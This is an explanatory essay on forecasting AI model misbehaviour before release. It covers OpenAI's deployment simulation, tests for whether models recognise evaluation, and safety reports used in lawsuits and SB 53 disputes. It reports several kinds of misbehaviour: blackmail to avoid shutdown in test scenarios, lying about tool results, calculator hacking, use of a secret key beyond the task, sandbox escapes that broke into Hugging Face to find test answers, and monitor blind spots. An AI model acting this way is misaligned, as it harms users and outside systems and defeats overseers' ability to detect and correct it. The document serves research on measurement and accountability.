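When the question is whether a model can do a task, the method could serve both traditions. Zhou and colleagues propose using it to reject queries that a model will probably get wrong. If the benefit agency could predict which claims its software would decide wrongly, it could send those claims to a person before anyone lost income.

### Predicting from model internals

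Model internals are the computations inside a network. They might help predict behavior in new situations because two models can give the same answers on a test for different reasons, and those reasons determine how each model behaves when circumstances change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

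One task in Huang and colleagues' study asks whether an item's price falls between two limits. A model that solves it systematically should compare the price with each limit and then combine the results. Earlier research had proposed and verified this scheme, so they could locate the part of the network that holds the intermediate results. When the model answers a new question, they copy the intermediate results from that question into the model while it works on familiar ones. If the model then repeats its answer to the new question, regardless of the familiar questions' other details, that answer probably came from the systematic method, so they predict that it is correct.

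Changing details that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, made the new questions unfamiliar and the models less accurate. On these altered questions, the method improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier approaches, which relied on the model's confidence or on internal signals with no known role in the answer. On familiar questions, it was about as good as the confidence scores or slightly better, so its main advantage was on unfamiliar questions, where the evaluator most needs help.

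This method requires somebody to understand the mechanism first. A researcher can write down the correct procedure for comparing a price with two limits, but there is no agreed account of how a model comes to invent a source, and no formula for the correct answer to most requests people make of a chatbot. The method also requires access to the network itself, which outsiders don't have for most leading commercial models. A claimant or her lawyer could not repeat the analysis, so they would have to trust the developer or an auditor with special access.

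*Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) does not need a known mechanism. It trains a second program to forecast, before a language model starts its answer, the model's internal activity during that answer. Simple classifiers could extract some useful information from the forecasts about behaviors including deception. But the quality of the forecasts depended heavily on how many kinds of prompt the program had trained on, and it was still improving at the largest scale tested. For the behavior experiment, the program had also trained on other prompts from the same unusual collection as the test prompts. Predictions based on a model's internal activity therefore still require a representative set of situations.

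### When training and tests do not carry over

When a developer changes a model in response to its test results, the tests can become less informative. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes fictional dilemmas in which one of Anthropic's Claude models could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well cut the misbehavior rate only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its values cut the rate to about 3%.

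However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Their best alternative used conversations very different from the test, in which users described their own ethical problems and Claude gave thoughtful advice. It matched the best result from the test-like scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit.

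Two system cards could both report a blackmail rate near zero and still justify different forecasts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that rate after training on scenarios similar to the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer that bases a forecast on a good test result should say whether it trained the model on similar cases.

Anthropic's September 2026 report, the source of the monitoring figures above, describes a failure of prediction in more serious circumstances. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described the exercises as simulations with no internet connection, but someone had configured them wrongly. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that their surroundings were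 real.

Anthropic had not anticipated this in its testing before release. It had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, so the incidents belong to the third forecasting task rather than the fourth. The situation was new because no test had combined mixed signals about whether the exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

Anthropic has since built a test with those features. In 150 simulated runs, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates have a defined behavior and a method of detection, but they do not forecast ordinary use, because the automated auditor that ran the test was trying to provoke misbehavior and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in deployment. The models also took these actions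 only while treating some part of the situation as fake, which raises the problem of evaluation awareness.

The first three incidents involved six runs, which Anthropic found by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, a rate of roughly 4 in 100,000. This is not a careful estimate either, because the transcripts came from several models and the search missed some cases. The 82% rate is nearly 20,000 times higher, mainly because few of the searched transcripts would have presented the same combination of pressures. To forecast from either number, the evaluator would need to know how often users will put the model under those pressures. Anthropic says that building tests that represent a model's behavior in deployment is an open research problem.

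## Forecasting misbehavior before a model is released

OpenAI designed its deployment simulation, which produced the calculator-hacking forecast, to build representative tests from real conversations. The new model replies to conversations people have had with the current model. If these resemble the conversations the new model will have after release, its share of bad replies is a forecast of how often it will misbehave.

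### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues divide the work into five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. Keep each message and everything before it, and delete what came after.
2. Have the new model reply to each of these messages, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated search through the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
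4. Add any important finds to the list, fix the grading model's instructions for every item, and count. The rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and publish the errors.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a trip to Japan, and after the old model provides a plan, asks what it would cost in dollars. The simulation keeps both of the user's messages and the old model's plan, then has the new model answer the question about cost. The new model might look up the exchange rate, or it might invent one and imply that it looked it up. The user never sees this reply, so the simulation can't show how they would have responded. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

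The grading instructions have to stay the same between the fourth and fifth steps. Otherwise, a developer that forecast 10 lies per 100,000 replies and then found 40 could narrow its definition of a lie until the count matched the forecast.

The study covered four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of model behavior. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine included cases where the model lied about a tool's results, claimed to have finished work it hadn't, or stated in its reasoning that it was being tested.

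Williams and colleagues also preregistered three hypotheses, filing them publicly before looking at the outcomes. The first was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The second was that they would be more accurate than forecasts based on "Challenging Prompts", a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used those prompts in its system cards. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in real use more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies.

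### Predicting whether a behavior will become more common

The simulation did well at predicting the direction of large changes. The comparison with difficult prompts covers nine kinds of harmful content across three model changes, or 27 cases. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7.

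Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because those prompts never drew extremist content from any of the models and so gave no direction of change. Without the extremism cases, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10, a much smaller lead. But the ties also show a weakness of a fixed set of prompts, which is that it can't detect a change in a behavior it never provokes.

In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than chance. These errors matter less because few release decisions would depend on a 10% change in a rare behavior.

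An evaluator does not know in advance which rates will change a lot, so she needs to know how often a large simulated change turns out to be real. In the published figures, the simulated rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases, and the real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of those 12. This result is encouraging, but it excludes the deceptive behaviors, which had the largest errors.

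### Predicting the rate

For rates, Williams and colleagues mostly use a multiplicative error. If *r*₁ is the forecast and *r*₂ is the observed rate, the error is

max(*r*₁/*r*₂, *r*₂/*r*₁)

Error here is the factor by which a forecast is too high or too low, so a forecast of 10 has an error of 2 whether the true rate is 5 or 20. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary of the work, gives a median error of 1.5 across the releases. The table compares five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption of no change. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

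| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

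In the first row, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. In the last three rows, the previous model's rates would have been better forecasts than the simulation's predictions.

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the behaviors are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will correlate well with the observed rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 and a median error of 1.5, based on the published figures. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast instead gives 0.87 and 1.5.

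The formal test of the first hypothesis reached a similar result. It used a different score, which measures how surprising the observed count is under the forecast. For a forecast *p* and *K* bad replies out of *N*, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and lower is better. The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. This score gives more weight to common behaviors, so the poor forecast for fabricated facts roughly canceled the excellent one for lying about tools, and calculator hacking tipped the balance.

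Williams and colleagues note that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. Where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 where it changed less. However, selecting the categories that changed most automatically puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage. The fairer conclusion is that the simulation can warn of some large changes that can't be predicted from the old rates, but it adds error when little has changed.

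### What the team predicted, and when

The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. It first looked at the real rates on April 21, then found and corrected two mistakes in its analysis. The table shows how the simulation performed at each stage and the probability of a result at least that good if the simulation had no real advantage.

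| Version | Categories where it beat "no change" | Probability by chance | Categories where it beat difficult prompts | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| After the update, before seeing the outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Only the forecasts in the first row could have informed the release decision, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. The forecasts in the second row look much better partly because of the two mistakes. One had weakened the forecasts from difficult prompts. The other, a copying error, put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look like a bad prediction.

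Williams and colleagues published both corrections even though the changes hurt their case. They also advise against treating the final comparison with difficult prompts as confirmation of the second hypothesis, because they corrected it after seeing the outcomes. This history is good evidence that the reporting is honest. It also shows why readers need dates and versions in addition to a claim that someone registered a forecast in advance.

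### Why the largest forecast was wrong

For calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over 100 million replies, the developer would expect 1,700 cases and get 35,200. The forecast also got the direction wrong, implying a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 when the rate actually tripled.

A forecast like this can fail because users have changed what they ask, or because the simulated product differs from the real one. To separate the two causes, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and requests were the same, any difference from real use had to come from the simulation. Comparing this replay with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, isolates the effect of the change in requests.

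Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast missed by a factor of 21, so the imperfect copy must account for a factor of at least 8 (21/2.5 ≈ 8). Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed. Their explanation is plausible for a behavior that consists of misusing a browser, but only a later forecast can confirm that the fix works.

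Changes in what users ask may be a bigger problem for other releases. Typical behavior varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made to the product, such as new standing instructions to the model. The team sampled conversations from a long period of past use, and now thinks the most recent ones might have worked better.

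### Searching for new kinds of misbehavior

The only evidence that the search for new misbehavior works also comes from calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search of a simulated GPT-5.1 release would have caught it, but they ran this test after the behavior was known, and the behavior was fairly common.

GPT-5.4 did not provide a second test, because the team found nothing new in its real conversations either. That agrees with the third hypothesis, though the conclusion assumes that the search detects every behavior that occurs at least ten times. A behavior with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of its occurring fewer than 10 times is about 0.5%. If there are at most ten such behaviors, the chance of missing at least one because it occurred fewer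 than 10 times is at most 5%.

A separate experiment in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about that assumption. OpenAI used a monitor that reads the work of its internal coding agents and rates misbehavior from 0 to 4. To imitate a kind of misbehavior nobody had thought of, OpenAI removed the description of a known kind from the monitor's instructions. Of the cases the monitor had previously rated 3, it still rated 95% at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers at the time mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed most of these cases.

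### Forecasts in published system cards

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts in its system cards. The GPT-5.5 card called them experimental and warned of "significant biases". It estimated that 56 per 100,000 of the model's replies would break the harassment policy before other safeguards intervened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, put the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol at 8.6 per 100,000.

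OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it simulated both models with the same methods for the July card. Most of the apparent 85% drop between the two cards must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI simulates or measures the behavior.

In the July card, OpenAI also admits that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use because it had changed the simulation too much. It promises to make such checks a priority. OpenAI therefore did not complete the fifth step, which makes the method accountable, for the first card after the study's own test case. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old grading instructions and running them on a sample of the new model's conversations, even after adopting better instructions.

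The newer simulation seems more faithful. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2, and the larger errors were mostly in rare categories, where chance could explain them. The July card also compares one simulated model with another, which cancels any bias common to both. This comparison predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 40% in bad responses about mental health.

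### Whether models can tell that they are in a simulation

A forecast is of little use if the model behaves better because it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they had a separate copy of the model judge whether each conversation was a test. Second, they searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that its alignment was being tested. Third, they searched it for any reasoning about how the model might be graded or monitored.

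| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges the conversation to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% in tests for scheming, 1.2% in tests for cheating |
| Reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Ordinary tests are easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When the separate copy mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

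The model suspected a test less often in the simulation than in real use. One reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post suggests that models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that the basic simulation may have contained fewer of these surprises. If so, the low figure is partly due to the simulation's lack of realism.

These results are strong for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat but weaker for newer models doing long tasks with tools, where a simulation has to imitate far more than a conversation.

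### Simulating coding agents

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and what it does next depends on the results. The developer often can't recreate every file and outside service as it was at the time. It also can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems, because the model might cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model simulate the tools' responses. The team tried this on roughly 120,000 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. It gave the second model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared the real and simulated versions side by side and picked the one it thought was real. Without these resources, the judge mistook the simulated version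 for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The original record helps less when the new model takes a different path from the old one, as a model doing something new is likely to do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applied the method to a much more capable model in September. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged severe misbehavior, of a kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one case, Astra was asked by a user to investigate duplicate notifications and extracted a secret key from a running service, which it used to read Slack messages.

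Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so OpenAI considers the judge's verdicts more informative than this comparison. The simulated version passed as real 42.6% of the time, which was also a worse result than before. Leaving out the tasks in which either model showed awareness slightly increased Astra's advantage, from 53% to 57% fewer severe flags. But this check can't rule out awareness that a model doesn't write down.

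The 34 and the 73 also call for caution because the monitor relies on the chain of thought to detect misbehavior, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop could therefore be a drop in detection. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Astra also did better on tests of the models' actions. On very hard hacking exercises, for example, Sol attacked off-limits systems in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

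Even so, the simulation looks better than the alternative. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

### What the forecasts miss

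Simulation does little for very rare failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at all in a sample of one million is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Even then, someone would have to notice a single conversation among a million. By the same reasoning as for clean tests, it would take about 30 million simulated conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. OpenAI does not expect its approach to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on tests that deliberately provoke the worst harms.

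Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that the old model lacked. If a new model can manage someone's bank account for the first time, old ChatGPT conversations won't include requests to do so, however many are sampled. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work after such a sudden change. The GPT-5 releases they studied were fairly similar products.

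Errors by the grading model are harder to notice, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the figure used to check it. If it misses half of all lies, it will do so both before and after release, so the forecast can look perfect even though both numbers are half what they should be. Several categories also depend on the chain of thought. "Fabricated facts", for instance, means presenting something as true after indicating in the reasoning that it is not, so a model that stopped writing down its doubts would appear to have become more honest.

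Finally, the forecasts cover only part of real use. The study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and the interface other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. A vendor that rebuilt its benefit-fraud software on one of these models would use that interface, so the forecasts would not apply to its product. The forecasts also give one rate for all users, with no breakdown by group.

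### Whether outsiders can do the same with public data

Only the developer has the private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the main study. They can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

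*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on the old WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one, although nobody had seen the behavior when those conversations were written. This is probably the best evidence that public data can reveal problems specific to a new model.

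Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error on the deceptive behaviors rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it about tripled, presumably because the grader could no longer compare what the model wrote privately with what it told the user.

Public data did much worse on six behaviors involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. They must have calculated this figure differently from the average of 3.6, since these six make up most of the deceptive behaviors. They reasonably conclude that WildChat is a poor substitute for agentic use. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and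 3% were only a greeting.

They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Surprisingly, short, ordinary chats and elaborate tests of deception ranked the models almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll don't know why, but they suggest that models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high, or that common, minor faults may drive Petri's overall scores too.

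They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

WildChat's users were talking to the models behind ChatGPT, so their conversations may be a better guide to OpenAI's products than to other companies'. An auditor who uses WildChat to forecast how another company's model will behave can't measher errors, because only that company has the conversations she would need.

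## When safety reports are used to challenge their authors

An outsider who can't rerun a developer's tests can still compare what the developer has published with what it has done. Developers write system cards and risk reports to explain why they consider a model safe enough, but these documents also disclose methods, thresholds and weaknesses that an opponent can use. In 2025 and 2026, a bereaved family, a watchdog group and an independent evaluator used such documents to dispute a company's claims about its models.

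### The GPT-5 system card in the Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had used ChatGPT heavily. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. The complaint relies partly on product liability law, which Raji and colleagues had proposed as one remedy for software that fails.

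Adam used GPT-4o, but part of his family's case rests on the system card for a later model, GPT-5. OpenAI published that card in August 2025, four months after his death. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, quotes the family's argument that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations, yet the card suggests the company tested safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts". The family alleges that this created an "illusion of perfect safety scores" and concealed the danger.

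Arithmetic supports part of this argument. By the formula for clean tests, 1,000 prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. If failures are independent, someone who sends 300 messages at that rate has a 59% chance of getting at least one bad reply (1 − 0.997³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59). According to the complaint, Adam's use had reached more than 300 chats a day by April 2025. The family also argues that users are most vulnerable in long conversations, and single-prompt tests cannot measure a danger that arises only after many turns.

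OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the company's older standard tests for disallowed content as "relatively saturated", meaning that its models scored too well on them for the tests to reveal much progress. OpenAI therefore added harder tests, built from conversations that its existing models had handled badly. It warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average use. A plaintiff can therefore cite a poor score as evidence of a weakness, but not as an estimate of how likely an ordinary user is to encounter it.

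GPT-5's card is also indirect evidence of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o before its release in May 2024. To establish that, the lawyers would need the test records from that time, which they can demand in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant evidence. A published card can help them work out what to ask for.

Dated rules may be easier to use than test scores. The complaint compares successive versions of OpenAI's instructions to its models. It alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to keep the conversation going, and that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. If the lawyers have described the versions correctly, the comparison shows what OpenAI decided and when, but not what effect either change had.

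These documents cannot show how ChatGPT treated Adam, so the family also relies on his conversations and the output of OpenAI's moderation software. Hendrix reports that, according to the suit, the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The case therefore combines a general document about how the system performs with a record of what it did to one person, the same kinds of evidence that would help the benefit claimant.

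OpenAI responded to the first news reports with a public statement that described where its systems "can fall short" and promised improvements. The family wants damages, age verification and parental controls. It has also asked the court to order OpenAI to document the sources of its training data in auditable records.

Many similar suits have followed. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 1, 2026) calls it an open question whether the law can hold the company responsible.

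### The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI

The second dispute concerned a company's promises about future models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets a large developer choose its own safety rules but requires it to publish and follow them, and prohibits it from making misleading statements about its compliance. The state can therefore enforce a promise that a developer made voluntarily in its safety framework.

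OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels and sets safeguards for each. On February 5, 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law, SB 53. The group argued that the "High" rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

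OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the model's system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that readers might think any model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards before the company used it internally. OpenAI explained that it meant the safeguards are necessary when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

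The Midas Project reads the rule as having one condition, which GPT-5.3-Codex met, while OpenAI reads it as having a second, which the company believed the model did not meet. The difference matters because OpenAI conceded in the same card that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate under the stricter standard. It reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, so it could not stop harm as it happened.

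Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. A company spokesperson told Nolan that it had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", meaning tests of something related, and that internal experts agreed. The card contains evidence for both sides:

- The model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out cyberattacks in several stages, which favors OpenAI.
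- Testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, saw it make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours.
- OpenAI itself wrote that the model's success in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no threshold for deciding when a model has it.

The last admission seems the most damaging. OpenAI had no direct evidence that the model lacked the ability and relied only on substitute tests and its staff's judgment. The Midas Project emphasized this, adding that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

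OpenAI also placed the burden of proof differently for the two abilities. It had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High capability in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it "cannot rule out the possibility". For long-range autonomy, OpenAI said it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability and treated the model as lacking it. If OpenAI had applied the cautious rule to both, it would have needed the extra safeguards even on its own reading of the framework. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference in the card, although the cybersecurity precaution was probably less burdensome for it than a delay while it built new controls on internal use.

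Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI could have avoided most of the trouble by revising the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little: a company may adopt any plan it likes and change it, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. SB 53 is therefore a better check on honesty than on danger, since a company can lawfully follow a weak plan.

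The Midas Project needed only two public documents and a careful reading to make its accusation, whereas the Idaho plaintiffs had spent more than $40,000 on experts before they understood a spreadsheet. The group can't order an investigation or see OpenAI's internal records, though. Penalties under SB 53 could run into the millions of dollars, but the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the public could not tell whether any authority was considering the complaint.

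### What the state laws require, and incidents before release

Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They must also describe how they protect their models from theft. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The law also protects whistleblowers.

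New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers above a similar revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit could help someone in the Midas Project's position more than another published document, provided that the auditors can see internal test results and the public can see their conclusions.

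Publication and reporting duties help outsiders only with the events those duties cover. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with its usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected it to the outside. They then broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test.

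OpenAI disclosed the incident, though SB 53 did not require it to. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law's reporting requirement covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes safety evaluations of this kind. Companies send required reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and do not have to tell the public. One of the models involved was unreleased, so it had no published system card for outsiders to compare with its behavior.

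Break-ins during development are some of the best evidence about novel behavior. If companies may keep them private, anyone who wants to dispute a forecast will see mainly the tests that a developer chose to write up, which is a serious gap. By July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed models breaking out of their test environments, as KQED noted. Outsiders could not tell whether other companies' models had behaved better or those companies had kept quiet. Meta and Google later confirmed incidents of their own.

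In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to go further and require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. One executive at an AI control company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules might protect people and also OpenAI, whose smaller competitors would struggle to pay for them. For outsiders to learn about the incidents, the law would also need to make developers publish what they find, perhaps after a delay so that they can fix the flaws first.

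### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some outsiders already see material that a company leaves out of its public reports. METR, a nonprofit, tests frontier models and reviews developers' arguments about risk. Anthropic has let METR read private versions of its risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR found that the evidence in the report did not establish this conclusion. A survey of how staff used the model had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating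 it. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

The next report, Anthropic's much longer *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Numbered claims make a report easier to dispute because a critic can reject one without having to answer the rest.

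METR reviewed two parts of this report with different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but removed nothing. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR also had extensive access to other private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

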